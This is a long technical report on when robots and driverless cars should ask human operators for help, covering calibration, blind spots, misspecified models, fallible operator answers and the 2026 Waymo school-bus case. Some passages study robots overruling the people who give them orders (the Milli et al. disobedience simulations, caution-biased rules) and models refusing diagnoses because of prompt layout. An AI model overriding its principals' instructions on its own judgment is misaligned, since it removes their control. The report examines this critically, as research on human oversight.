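The untrained model was confidently wrong, so calibration put all six actions in every set, which met the guarantee but left every decision to the person. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, and the extra penalty removed about a quarter of the remaining questions. At a target of 85%, the extra penalty reduced the share of steps with a question from 3.7% to 1.0%, but at 96% only from 14.4% to 13.3%. An earlier method that also penalizes large sets, but lacks the penalty used in ordinary training, made no progress from this starting point, and the robot kept asking at every step.

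A designer can also change how options enter the set without changing the model. The usual method is designed to keep the average number of options small, but the robot must interrupt the operator whether the set has two options or five. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows slightly longer sets on average so that more sets have exactly one option. At the same coverage, it can often reduce the share of sets without exactly one option by a large fraction, such as 20%. A robot using this method would ask fewer questions. The permitted number of misses would stay the same, but more of them may occur when the robot acts without asking.

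Every guarantee in this line of work requires new situations to resemble the calibration examples. Wang and colleagues tested situations that differed, running 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars while keeping the threshold from the original world. With CoFineLLM, the robot asked for help on 6.0% of steps and had correct plans for 98.1% of missions, compared with 11.7% and 95.1% with ordinary training. Both methods stayed above the 95% target, although the guarantee no longer applied. The four types of mission were unchanged, so the test mainly varied the objects and the size of the grid.

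Recalibrating is the safest response to a change. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate whenever their robot has learned from corrections, because the learning changes its behavior. But someone has to know that a change has happened. If the yard robot's calibration examples all come from quiet mornings, it may still fail to ask for help at four o'clock.

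## Wrong models that the robot does not suspect

Nearly all the methods described so far start from uncertainty the robot already represents, such as a range of possible MDPs, a feature marked "unknown" or a prediction set with two options. The main objection to relying on questions is that the most damaging errors may involve things the robot's model leaves out, where the robot has no uncertainty to prompt a question.

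### Why zero probability never leads to a question

A hospital robot can carry its samples down a ramp or wait for the elevator (the numbers are invented). The values are the same as in the plaza example: 10 for the ramp if the floor is dry, −40 if it is wet and the robot may slide into somebody, and 4 for the elevator. Let $w$ be the robot's probability that the floor is wet. When $w$ is below 12%, the robot takes the ramp unless it is told that the floor is wet. As in the plaza, that warning is worth 44, so the expected myopic gain of asking is $44\,w$. If asking carries a penalty of 3, the robot asks only when $w$ is above about 7%. A smaller penalty lowers that threshold, but at $w = 0$ the expected gain is zero, so any penalty above zero keeps the robot from asking.

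Experience doesn't help either. Suppose the robot slips on half its trips down a wet ramp and on 1 in 1,000 trips down a dry one. After a slip, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wet} \mid \text{slip}) = \frac{0.5\,w}{0.5\,w + 0.001\,(1-w)}$$

If the floor stays the same between trips, each slip multiplies the odds of a wet floor by 500. A robot that initially put the probability of a wet floor at one in a million would be 99% sure of it after three slips, but a robot that started at zero would still be at zero after a hundred slips.

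Designers seldom assign a possibility zero probability on purpose. More often they leave out the variable, so the robot cannot ask whether the floor is wet and attributes its slips to something it can represent, such as worn tires. Reserving some probability for "something else", as KnowNo does with its option E, at least lets the robot allow for the chance that its list of possibilities may be incomplete. But the designer must choose that probability, and estimate how bad "something else" might be, without knowing what it is.

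### When two situations look the same

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a driverless car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car can't tell an ambulance from a large white car. It should pull over for the ambulance and keep driving for the white car, but it has learned only to keep driving. More practice in the simulator wouldn't help. Retraining the car on real roads could also go wrong, because a car that can't tell the two apart has to treat them alike.

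They therefore leave the policy as it is and have the robot learn where to ask for help. Let $o$ be what the robot observes, $\pi(o)$ the action it would take, and $S(o)$ the set of real situations that look like $o$ to the robot. The observation is a blind spot if

$$\text{for at least one } s \in S(o), \text{ the action } \pi(o) \text{ is unacceptable in } s$$

The evidence for this comes from a person who can see the real situation. That person will approve of driving on behind the white car and object to it behind the ambulance, so the robot receives contradictory judgments about what looks to it like the same situation. One reliable objection is enough to prove that the observation is a blind spot. Even a hundred approvals don't prove that the observation is safe, because they may all come from encounters with white cars.

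Demonstrations give weaker evidence, because when the person acts differently from the robot, the robot's action may have been wrong or both actions may have been fine. The method therefore uses an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to estimate how common blind spots are and how often each kind of judgment is misleading. It uses these estimates to decide which observations are probably blind spots, then trains a classifier to predict blind spots among observations the person never judged. The classifier can work only if blind spots go along with something the robot does observe, such as size and color in the case of ambulances, which tend to be large and white.

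Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who first posed the problem in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), tested the method in two simple video games with a simulated operator. In one, the player catches falling fruit with a paddle. It learns with good fruit only, then meets bad fruit that it should avoid but can't tell from the good. The scores below are for observations the operator hadn't judged. They combine the share of warnings that were right with the share of blind spots found, and a perfect score is 1. A strict operator accepts only the best action, while a lenient one objects only to bad mistakes.

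| Source of the judgments | Strict operator | Lenient operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operator judges the robot's action in random situations | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Operator watches the robot and corrects it | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Operator demonstrates, and the robot counts every difference as a possible error | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Operator demonstrates, then says which differences matter | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Random situations gave by far the best results because the other sources left gaps. An operator who demonstrates good play stays away from bad fruit, so the robot learns nothing about being close to it. An operator who corrects the robot steers it away before it reaches the worst situations.

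In the other game, a bird flies between pipes and has to approach copper pipes differently from steel ones, which look the same to it. With a lenient operator, a player that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. A player that learned from corrections scored −125 and asked 14% of the time. It avoided more than half of the loss with a modest number of questions, but was still far from safe. A player that learned from demonstrations and was then told which differences mattered scored −373, worse than never asking. The operator had cleared the opening moves as harmless, so the player didn't ask for help and then flew into danger.

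One improvement was to predict where a corrected move would have led and treat the states that followed as suspect too. This brought the score closer to what the robot would get by always asking. However, the simulated operator answered instantly and never tired, and some experiments used 50,000 judgments. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect real people to react late, which would leave the robot unsure which action they objected to.

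### Poor fit as a warning

A hospital robot that considers only dry floors will still assign a probability of 1 to the floor being dry after three slips in a row, even though its model gives three such slips a probability of one in a billion. Bayes' rule discards this information when it rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A robot that also tracks how well its best explanation fits the observations can detect that something is wrong, even if its model has no variable for the cause.

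*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a small drone flying around a person on foot. In one example, the drone's model predicts that the person will walk straight to a known goal, but the person walks around spilled coffee that the drone doesn't know about. Each step of the detour is improbable under the model, so the drone lowers its confidence in the model and predicts a wider range of movements. Because it accepts only plans with a predicted collision risk of at most 1%, it must then give the person more room. The drone never learns about the spill, and it would have had no warning if nobody had walked around it.

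The same test can reveal that the robot's list of possible human goals is too short. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives orders but may disobey them. The robot infers from the orders how much the person cares about each feature of an action, then takes the action it calculates the person would prefer. Because people sometimes give poor orders, a robot with the right list of features eventually does better than one that always obeys. If features are missing, the robot disobeys more than it should and can do worse than if it had always obeyed. Irrelevant features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient, and it still eventually reaches the best possible performance. It is therefore safer for a designer to include a feature when unsure whether the operator cares about it.

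To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders. For each order separately, the robot finds the preferences that best explain it and checks whether the order is the best action under those preferences. Suppose three routes take two, five and eight minutes, and the robot's model includes no other difference between them. No preference about time makes the five-minute route the best one, so an order to take it suggests that the person cares about something else. If too many orders fail the check, the robot goes on obeying. In simulation, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not hurt those with a complete set of features. The robot could also ask the person what is special about the five-minute route.

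Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, worked with a real robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The person guides the arm along a path $x$. The robot knows of three features $\Phi(x)$, which are efficiency, closeness to the table and closeness to a laptop, and has to infer the weights $\theta$ that the person gives them:

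$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,\theta^{T}\Phi(x)}$$

$\beta$ measures how closely the person's path follows the weights. Other methods usually fix it in advance, as the yard robot did with $\alpha$ when it asked what the operator would do at the gate. Here the robot estimates $\beta$ together with the weights. If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every possible $\theta$, nothing the robot knows of explains the path well. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask in that case.

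Twelve people demonstrated several tasks to the robot. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right explanation. The robot had no feature for distance from the person, so when people kept the cup away from their own bodies, its confidence was correctly low for every explanation. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly concluded with high confidence that people were avoiding the laptop. The robot also made the opposite error. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually instead of at once, and the robot could not explain single demonstrations well even though it had the right feature.

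In a second study, 12 other people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. If a correction fitted the robot's features poorly, the robot learned less from it. Learning less significantly reduced errors when people were correcting something the robot had no feature for, and made no significant difference otherwise. The study didn't test whether asking the person at that point would have helped.

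A model fits poorly only if the robot observes something improbable under that model. The car behind the ambulance makes no such observation, because it registers the ambulance only as a white car on an ordinary road.

### Asking according to measured accuracy

A robot that can't tell which of its diagnoses are wrong can still use a measurement of how often they are wrong. Eshika Pathak and Leela Krishna built *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, published in September 2026, around this measurement. This is the robot from the start of the report that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The right repair costs 1. A wrong repair adds 10, which makes 11 in total. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the expected cost of acting is

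$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 11 = 11 - 10p$$

A question costs 3. The person is right 80% of the time, wrong 5% and unhelpful 15%, and after an unhelpful reply the robot has to rely on its own diagnosis. The expected cost of asking is therefore

$$3 + 0.80 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 11 + 0.15 \times (11 - 10p) = 6 - 1.5p$$

The two costs are equal when $8.5p = 5$, which gives the threshold of about 59% mentioned earlier. Setting $p$ to 0.4 and 0.8 gives the costs quoted there, with asking having the lower cost at 0.4 and acting at 0.8.

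The general threshold simplifies to

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{q_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{ask}}/C_{\text{wrong}}}{1 - q_{\text{unhelpful}}}$$

where the $q$ terms are the probabilities of wrong and unhelpful replies, $C_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of a question and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ the extra cost of a wrong repair. The cost of the right repair drops out. It also matters how the person fails. If the 20% of replies that don't give the right cause were all wrong, the threshold would be 50%, and if they were all unhelpful, it would be 62.5%.

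To find out what a robot could infer about its failures, Pathak and Krishna simulated an arm that picks up objects and gave it faults with known causes. They trained classifiers to identify the cause from each sensor's data.

| Type of failure | Possible causes | Sensor | Accuracy | Always guessing the most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Weak grip, heavy object, slippery surface | Force and gripper | 0.99 | 0.35 |
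| Grasp | The same | Camera | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Detection | Object hidden, missing or called by an unknown name, or dim light | Camera | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Placement | Container closed, full or out of reach | Camera | 1.00, but 0.61 from new camera angles | 0.40 |

The high placement score can mislead. One of the faults moved the container, and the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture, so it failed when the camera moved. Part of the gap between force and camera data for grasp failures comes from the simulator, which doesn't draw weight, friction or grip strength. A real camera might show the arm sagging under a heavy load.

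Pathak and Krishna next gave the camera images to six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. On grasp failures, none did better than always guessing the most common cause. On detection failures, the best score was 0.42, less than half the simple classifier's score on images of the same failures.

How often the models refused to diagnose a failure depended heavily on the layout of the prompt, so apparent caution was often a reaction to the order of the options. Three models were tested on both grasp and detection failures with the option "cannot be determined" moved from the end of the list to the beginning. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type, the share of refusals fell from 78–100% to 0–6%. With that option first, one model chose whichever cause came second in the list for 33 of 35 grasp failures. Two related models, both called Cosmos, however,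 refused to diagnose nearly all grasp failures in any layout.

The models' stated confidence was no better a guide. One model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure, and another reported 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. The only useful signal was the probabilities that one model, Pixtral, assigned to its answers when it had force data. A rule to ask the operator when confidence is low would therefore have failed with almost all of these models.

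Giving the models the force data as ten lines of text helped more than any change to the prompt. Four of the six models then beat the guessing baseline for grasp failures, with accuracies of 0.46 to 0.54 compared with 0.40. A fifth did with both the text and the images. The robot had already recorded this data, and reading it is much less disruptive than interrupting somebody. With a penalty of 6 for asking a question and 0.5 for reading the sensor, reading the sensor was the best choice for four of the six models.

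The models also made poor choices about when to ask. With an accuracy of about 32%, a model should ask when a question costs less than about 5.3. Three models always asked when the researchers stated a cost, even a cost of 10. Another asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when a question cost 1. A single reply raised the accuracy of four models to between 70% and 81%, but these replies named the cause in nearly the same words as the list of options. When the reply was worded more like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, and fell much less for the other two.

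Pathak and Krishna tested small models on only about 35 failures of each type, and did not try the much stronger commercial models. Other models' confidence may be more reliable, but these results show that a designer should measure a model's accuracy before using its confidence to decide when the robot asks the operator.

### Finding errors that the robot can't detect

Pathak and Krishna recommend staging failures of each type before a robot goes into service, measuring how often its diagnoses are right, and setting a threshold for each type from the real costs. The measurement must be repeated whenever the robot, its surroundings or the costs change. This takes few resources and doesn't rely on the robot's own estimate of its accuracy. But with 25 staged failures, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, too large to distinguish 55% accuracy from 65%. The larger problem is that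 people can stage only the failures they think of. Like a conformal guarantee, a measured accuracy is also an average, so it can hide a kind of situation in which the robot is always wrong.

Adding a sensor can remove a blind spot. A clock would have been enough in the factory yard, and a moisture sensor would give the hospital robot the variable it lacks. However, somebody has to suspect the gap before they can choose the sensor, and the robot has to be able to use the data. One of Pathak and Krishna's six models couldn't diagnose grasp failures even when it was given the force readings.

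Random audits can catch errors that nobody suspects. The robot, or the people who run it, picks decisions at random, however confident the robot was, and an operator judges them. The results from the fruit game favor this approach, but a game can generate any situation, while a working robot can sample only the situations it gets into. Audits also find common blind spots much faster than rare ones. If 1 crossing in 20 falls at the end of a shift, 59 random audits have a 95% chance of including at least one such crossing. If only 1 in 1,000 does, the same chance requires about 3,000 audits. The operator must also see more than the robot's description of the situation, or the audit will have the same blind spot as the robot.

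The robot could also ask about the model itself: "Is there anything about this ramp that I should know?" It can't calculate the expected myopic gain of this question because it can't list the unexpected answers in advance. The designer would have to schedule the question by a fixed rule, for example on the first day at a new site. Robots are unlikely to come up with such questions themselves. Pathak and Krishna analyzed the questions generated by two models in detail and found none about what had gone wrong. Almost all the questions were meant to confirm or rule out a cause on the list, even when they came right after a statement that the cause could not be determined.

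An open answer is useful only if the robot can add something new to its model. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, worked out when a decision-maker that doesn't know all its possible actions can still learn to act almost optimally. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, extended the problem to missing variables. Their learner starts with only some of the relevant variables and can't observe the others until an expert's advice makes it aware of them. It then expands its model and keeps what it has already learned. They prove that it ends up acting almost optimally, and in their simulations it learned to act optimally. But they assume an expert who knows the complete true model, never makes a mistake and communicates in a formal language. The learner must also be able to measure a new variable once it knows about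 it, and a robot without a moisture sensor could not measure moisture.

Finally, people can intervene without being asked. Innes and Lascarides' expert offers advice when the learner is doing badly enough, a better action was available and some time has passed since the last advice. These conditions prevent constant interruptions, but they let the learner make several mistakes first. That is acceptable when a mistake wastes a trip, but not when it causes a collision. To prevent the first collision, somebody has to be watching at the right moment, which an on-call operator won't be. People already there, such as the nurses on the ward or the guard at the gate, can help if they have a simple way to stop the robot, and an independent safety stop can act when nobody is looking.

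## What to do with an operator's answer, which may be wrong

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms, signals that require drivers in Texas to stop. An empty driverless Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

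The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes this sequence in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed. The board has not yet determined why the agent answered no. It also has not reported what the agent could see, what probability the car assigned to the signals being active, or whether the car checked the answer before it moved. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

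Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault that led its cars to pass school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a bus could move off too early because its software determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. As Waymo describes it, the fault did not involve remote agents. It appeared after a software release changed how the car predicts what other road users will do. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions, and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025.

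In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a recall query, a formal review of that recall, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It may therefore also look at the January case, but a car that moves off after an operator's wrong answer needs a different repair from one that moves off because of its own faulty reasoning. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the fix failed, and Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

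### Giving the answer a reliability

Cohn and colleagues' original version of expected myopic gain assumes that every answer is correct. The robot can instead treat the answer as evidence of known reliability and update its model by Bayes' rule.

In the plaza example, where the short route is worth 10 or −40 and the long route 4, let $w$ be the robot's probability that the plaza is crowded and $r$ the probability that the operator's answer is right. After the answer "crowded", the robot's new probability is

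$$P(\text{crowded} \mid \text{“crowded”}) = \frac{r\,w}{r\,w + (1-r)(1-w)}$$

A robot that is 95% sure of quiet has $w = 0.05$. If the operator is right 90% of the time, a warning raises the chance of a crowd to 0.045 / 0.14, or 32%. The warning is more likely to be false than true, but the robot should still follow it, because the long route is better whenever the chance of a crowd is above 12%. Switching to the long route raises the expected value from −6.07 to 4. The robot receives a warning on 14% of trips, so the gain from asking is 0.14 × 10.07 = 1.41, compared with 2.2 for a perfect operator. The chance that the robot enters a crowd falls from 5% to 0.5%, since the operator misses one crowd in ten.

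At 80% confidence, by contrast, asking an operator who may be wrong makes the robot less safe. Without asking, the robot takes the long route and meets no crowds. If it asks, it takes the short route whenever the operator says "quiet", and on 2% of trips the plaza is crowded despite that answer.

| How often the operator is right | Gain at 95% quiet | Chance of entering a crowd | Gain at 80% quiet | Chance of entering a crowd |
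|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot doesn't ask | – | 5% | – | 0% |
| 100% | 2.20 | 0% | 4.80 | 0% |
| 90% | 1.41 | 0.5% | 3.44 | 2% |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1% | 2.08 | 4% |
| 70% | 0 | 5% | 0.72 | 6% |

An operator who is right 70% of the time is useless to the confident robot, which would keep to the short route whatever the operator said. Asking breaks even when the operator is right about 72% of the time. A robot that trusted the 70% operator completely would therefore do slightly worse by asking, but would calculate that asking gained it 2.2.

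The two columns on the right resemble what happened in Austin, where the car had already acted cautiously and the operator's answer could only make it less cautious. For a robot in that position, asking saves time but adds some risk, and a calculation that assumes perfect answers sets that risk to zero.

Operators also answer more reliably on some subjects than on others. They know best how much they mind a delay, but they can be as wrong as anyone about whether a road is clear. The formula for learning from an operator's choice of action already allows for mistakes through $\alpha$. Questions of fact need their own error rate, preferably separate rates for false alarms and false reassurance. In the plaza at 80%, each percentage point of false reassurance increases the robot's loss by 0.088, and each point of false alarms increases it by 0.048.

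When the operator answers with a probability, the robot can treat the answer as a limited number of observations. Suppose the robot has seen the plaza quiet 8 times and crowded twice, and the operator says it is quiet 95% of the time. If the robot gives that answer the weight of 20 observations, it adds 19 quiet and 1 crowded to its counts. The totals are then 27 quiet and 3 crowded, so it estimates that the plaza is quiet 90% of the time. Under the original method, it would have adopted the operator's 95%.

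These figures have to be measured. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about remote assistance, and several described audits. Aurora records and reviews its sessions (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla checks randomly chosen help requests, and Waymo samples past events, according to their replies to Markey. None of them gives an error rate. To show with 95% confidence that agents miss active signals less than 1% of the time, a company would need about 300 cases in which the signals were active and the agent got every one right. The auditor would also need a better view than the agent had. Koopman notes that most of the school-bus reports come from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras.

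### Why operators give wrong answers

Sometimes the operator doesn't have the information needed to answer correctly. Pathak and Krishna's camera images didn't show the weight or friction behind a failed grasp, so a person who saw only those images would have the same limit as the classifiers. In Austin, three vehicles passed between the car and the bus, and the NTSB has not said whether they blocked the view. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks in its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* whether the agent's information was out of date. However, a short transmission delay probably wouldn't explain the answer if the signals were active the whole time the car waited.

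The wording of the question can also cause errors. The Austin prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" would be correct for both a school bus with its lights off and a delivery truck with its lights on, and the car could not distinguish the two cases from the reply. The prompt also called for a yes or a no, but an agent with a blocked view should reply "can't tell". If the plaza operator said "can't tell" on the 10% of occasions when they would otherwise be wrong, the gain at 80% quiet would rise from 3.44 to 4.32, and the chance of entering a crowd would return to zero.

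Cohn, Singh and Durfee's result on questions with a fixed number of answers suggests asking "Should I stay or go?" instead. That question would have let the agent consider everything in view, including any children at the kerb, whereas the actual prompt asked only about the signals. But the agent would then have to know traffic law as well as see the scene. Some companies have the vehicle propose a plan. Motional and May Mobility say in their replies that their agents can approve such a plan or suggest another. Busy agents may approve a plan simply because it is offered, but neither company reports how often agents approve a bad one.

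A robot can misread even a clear answer, as some of Pathak and Krishna's models did when a correct reply was in everyday words.

The evidence on haste is indirect. Waymo measures its agents' performance by "correctness and handling time" and wrote in its reply to Markey that an answer takes seconds on average. Motional also tracks how long agents take to resolve a request. These measures reward speed, though Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. Fatigue may matter too. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Nothing published so far indicates that the agent in Michigan was hurried or tired.

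Finally, the operator's own model may be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that people misremember where an object is or name the wrong container. On the road, an operator may be mistaken about the rules. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, which Markey's office considers a safety risk. Waymo says it trains them in local US road rules. Nobody has published a comparison of errors made by the Philippine and US agents, and the Austin agent was based in the US.

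### A second opinion, and a bias towards caution

The easiest safeguard is to send the operator the evidence along with the question. According to Zoox's letter to Markey, its agents can see and hear what the vehicle can, and can also see its planned next move. An agent who sees that the car is about to pass a bus has a reason to look at the bus again. But the agent can't see the bus's stop arm if a passing van hides it from the car's cameras.

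A second operator helps most when the first answer would make the robot less cautious. Suppose the plaza has an 80% chance of being quiet, and the robot takes the short route only if two operators both say "quiet". If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the second answer cuts the chance of entering a crowd from 2% to 0.2%. But it raises the gain by only 0.36, from 3.44 to 3.80, and each question subtracts 3, so the robot would not ask the second operator. It would do so only if the penalty for harm were much larger or a rule required two answers.

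Two agents' mistakes are probably not independent, because agents who look at the same blocked picture or learned the same wrong rule will tend to make the same mistake. If the second agent always repeats the first one's answer, the chance of entering a crowd stays at 2%, but the robot becomes more confident. Getting a view from a different camera angle would help more than asking a different person.

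Two opinions can even make a confident robot less safe. At 95% quiet, one "crowded" and one "quiet" from equally reliable operators cancel out, so the robot is back at 95% and takes the short route:

| Rule at 95% quiet | Gain before the cost of asking | Chance of entering a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 1.41 | 0.5% |
| Two operators, with their answers weighed equally | 1.73 | 0.95% |
| Two operators, and one warning is enough | 1.10 | 0.05% |

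Weighing the answers equally is best by the robot's own values because it avoids many needless detours. The last rule, which lets an answer add caution more easily than remove it, gives up 0.63 of that value but makes the robot 19 times less likely to enter a crowd. A designer who doesn't fully trust the figure of −40 or the reliability of 90% has good reason to prefer the last rule.

The same bias can follow from Bayes' rule alone if the robot keeps its own evidence in the calculation. Suppose a car is 80% sure (an invented number) that a bus's signals are active, and an agent who is right 90% of the time says they aren't. The car should then put the chance that they are active at 31%, which is still far too high for it to drive on. A second, independent "no" would lower the chance to 5%. The car would need four such answers in total to get below 1 in 1,000, so it would do better to wait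 until the bus leaves.

Waymo already applies an asymmetric rule to collisions. The company told Markey that a car that detects a collision alerts an agent to confirm it, but is meant to pull over with or without the confirmation. Under a similar rule for school buses, the car would stop if either it or an agent judged that it should, but would move off only when both agreed.

This bias makes robots wait more, and a car waiting in a traffic lane is a nuisance and sometimes a danger. The software in Waymo's recall went wrong because a feature for keeping out of other vehicles' way took priority over the bus's signals. The bias also shouldn't be treated as general permission to overrule people. Milli and colleagues' robots did worse than obedient ones when their models lacked a feature that mattered to the person giving the orders. A robot will usually do less damage by refusing an order to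 move on than by refusing an order to stop.

### Checking the answer against the world

Cheng and colleagues treat a person's correction as a claim that the robot can test. Their method, GAVA, chooses whether to accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker again. In one example, a person tells a household robot that the saltshaker it is looking for is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking carries a penalty of 0.25 and looking a penalty of 0.10, so the robot opens the cabinet. It finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

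To price a question to someone who may be wrong, GAVA uses the probability $\gamma$ that the reply settles the matter and the probability $\eta$ that a reply which does so is correct:

$$R_{CL} = C_{CL} + (1-\gamma)\,R_F + \gamma(1-\eta)\big[\pi\, C_{TR} + (1-\pi)\, C_{FA}\big]$$

Here $C_{CL}$ is the cost of asking and $\pi$ is the probability that the claim is true. $C_{TR}$ and $C_{FA}$ are the losses from rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one, and $R_F$ is the expected loss from the better of accepting and rejecting without more information. In one of the settings that Cheng and colleagues tested, a wrong decision costs 6, asking costs 1.75, $\gamma$ is 0.7 and $\eta$ is 0.9. If the claim is equally likely to be true or false, guessing has an expected loss of 3. Asking has an expected loss of 1.75 + 0.9 + 0.42 = 3.07, which is slightly worse. A robot that assumed a perfect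 speaker would calculate an expected loss of 1.75 and ask. Looking costs 1 for an open surface and up to 2 for a closed container.

The test of GAVA used a text-only simulation of household tasks, where each true claim had a false twin naming another location, so accepting every claim was right half the time. When the speakers were fallible, GAVA made no wrong decisions in 340 scenarios, largely because its first response in 306 of them was to go and look. A version that assumed perfect speakers decided wrongly in 7.6% of scenarios. The combined penalty for effort and errors was also lower when GAVA accounted for the speaker's reliability, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the setting with the lowest penalty for asking questions and the most reliable speakers, the version that assumed perfect speakers did better.

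Looking every time is wasteful, so Cheng and colleagues also gave the robot records of where objects usually are, which let it accept a plausible claim without checking. In a further 308 scenarios, this lowered the combined cost by about 0.5 per scenario but led to four wrong decisions. A robot that had the same records but only accepted or rejected claims, without ever looking or asking, made 32 wrong decisions. It is unclear whether looking helped a robot that had the records and could ask, because that difference was small enough to be chance.

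Claims were unusually easy to check in the simulation. When the robot opened a cabinet, it received a complete and correct list of the contents, so a missing saltshaker proved the claim false. A car's cameras give no such list and can miss a stop arm that is there. GAVA's rule for incomplete observations, which treats a claim as unknown rather than false when evidence is missing, suits driving better. The speakers were also simulated, and every method finished every task, so a wrong decision only added steps.

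### Do driverless cars reject dangerous advice?

To guard against bad advice, the companies rely mainly on the vehicle to make the final decision. Their letters say that Waymo's system is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe" and that Nuro's overrides input that could create a risk. Zoox writes that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the agent's picture were out of date. Tesla's agents have more power than the other companies' agents and can drive a vehicle directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort, within limits that the software enforces. Markey's office concludes that the Austin case casts doubt on the assurance that vehicles will reject unsafe guidance, because the car followed it.

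That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, since the NTSB has published only the order of events and has not determined the cause. But the case does reveal a gap in the assurance. Waymo's example of a rejected suggestion is a car that delayed taking a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it, which the car's sensors can detect without help. In Austin, the car asked about the bus's signals, and the agent told it they were off. If the car accepted that answer, passing the bus was ordinary driving, and a check for obstacles in its path would have found nothing wrong.

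Waymo makes a similar distinction in its recall report, noting that its cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past a stopped bus. That ability may be why nobody has been hurt. But buses have stop arms because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any driver to react. So a vehicle that rejects every path its sensors show to be dangerous can still accept a wrong answer from an operator and drive where it shouldn't.

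The companies have published too little to show how often this happens. Markey asked each of them for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential. Interiano, replying for Aurora, wrote that the company's agents only give advice, but did not say whether any such event had occurred. None of the letters includes the number of operator answers that vehicles rejected.

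The NTSB could help most by reporting the probability that the car's software assigned to the signals being active just before it asked the agent. If that probability was high, the software gave too much weight to the agent's one-word answer, and a rule that kept the car's own evidence in the calculation would have kept the car stopped. If it was low, no such rule would have helped, and the remedy is to improve what the car can detect and what it shows the agent.

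## What the robot does while it waits, and how many robots one operator can serve

The Waymo car in Austin could safely wait for its agent's reply because every driver on that road had to stop for the bus. Many robots can't wait where they are; a truck on a freeway, for example, can't stop in its lane until someone answers. Asking therefore protects people only if the robot has something safe to do while it waits and a fallback, such as pulling over, if no answer comes.

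### Stopping is not always safe

| While it waits, the robot | This works when | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stops where it is | It moves slowly and nobody needs the space | It blocks a traffic lane, a doorway or an ambulance |
| Pulls over | There is room, and it can get there without help | The maneuver may need the judgment it was asking for |
| Slows down | The doubtful spot is some way off and replies take seconds | It gains little time, and a slow vehicle on a fast road is a hazard |
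| Carries on with work that no answer would change | Part of the job is the same whatever the operator says | It may pass the point where the answer was useful |

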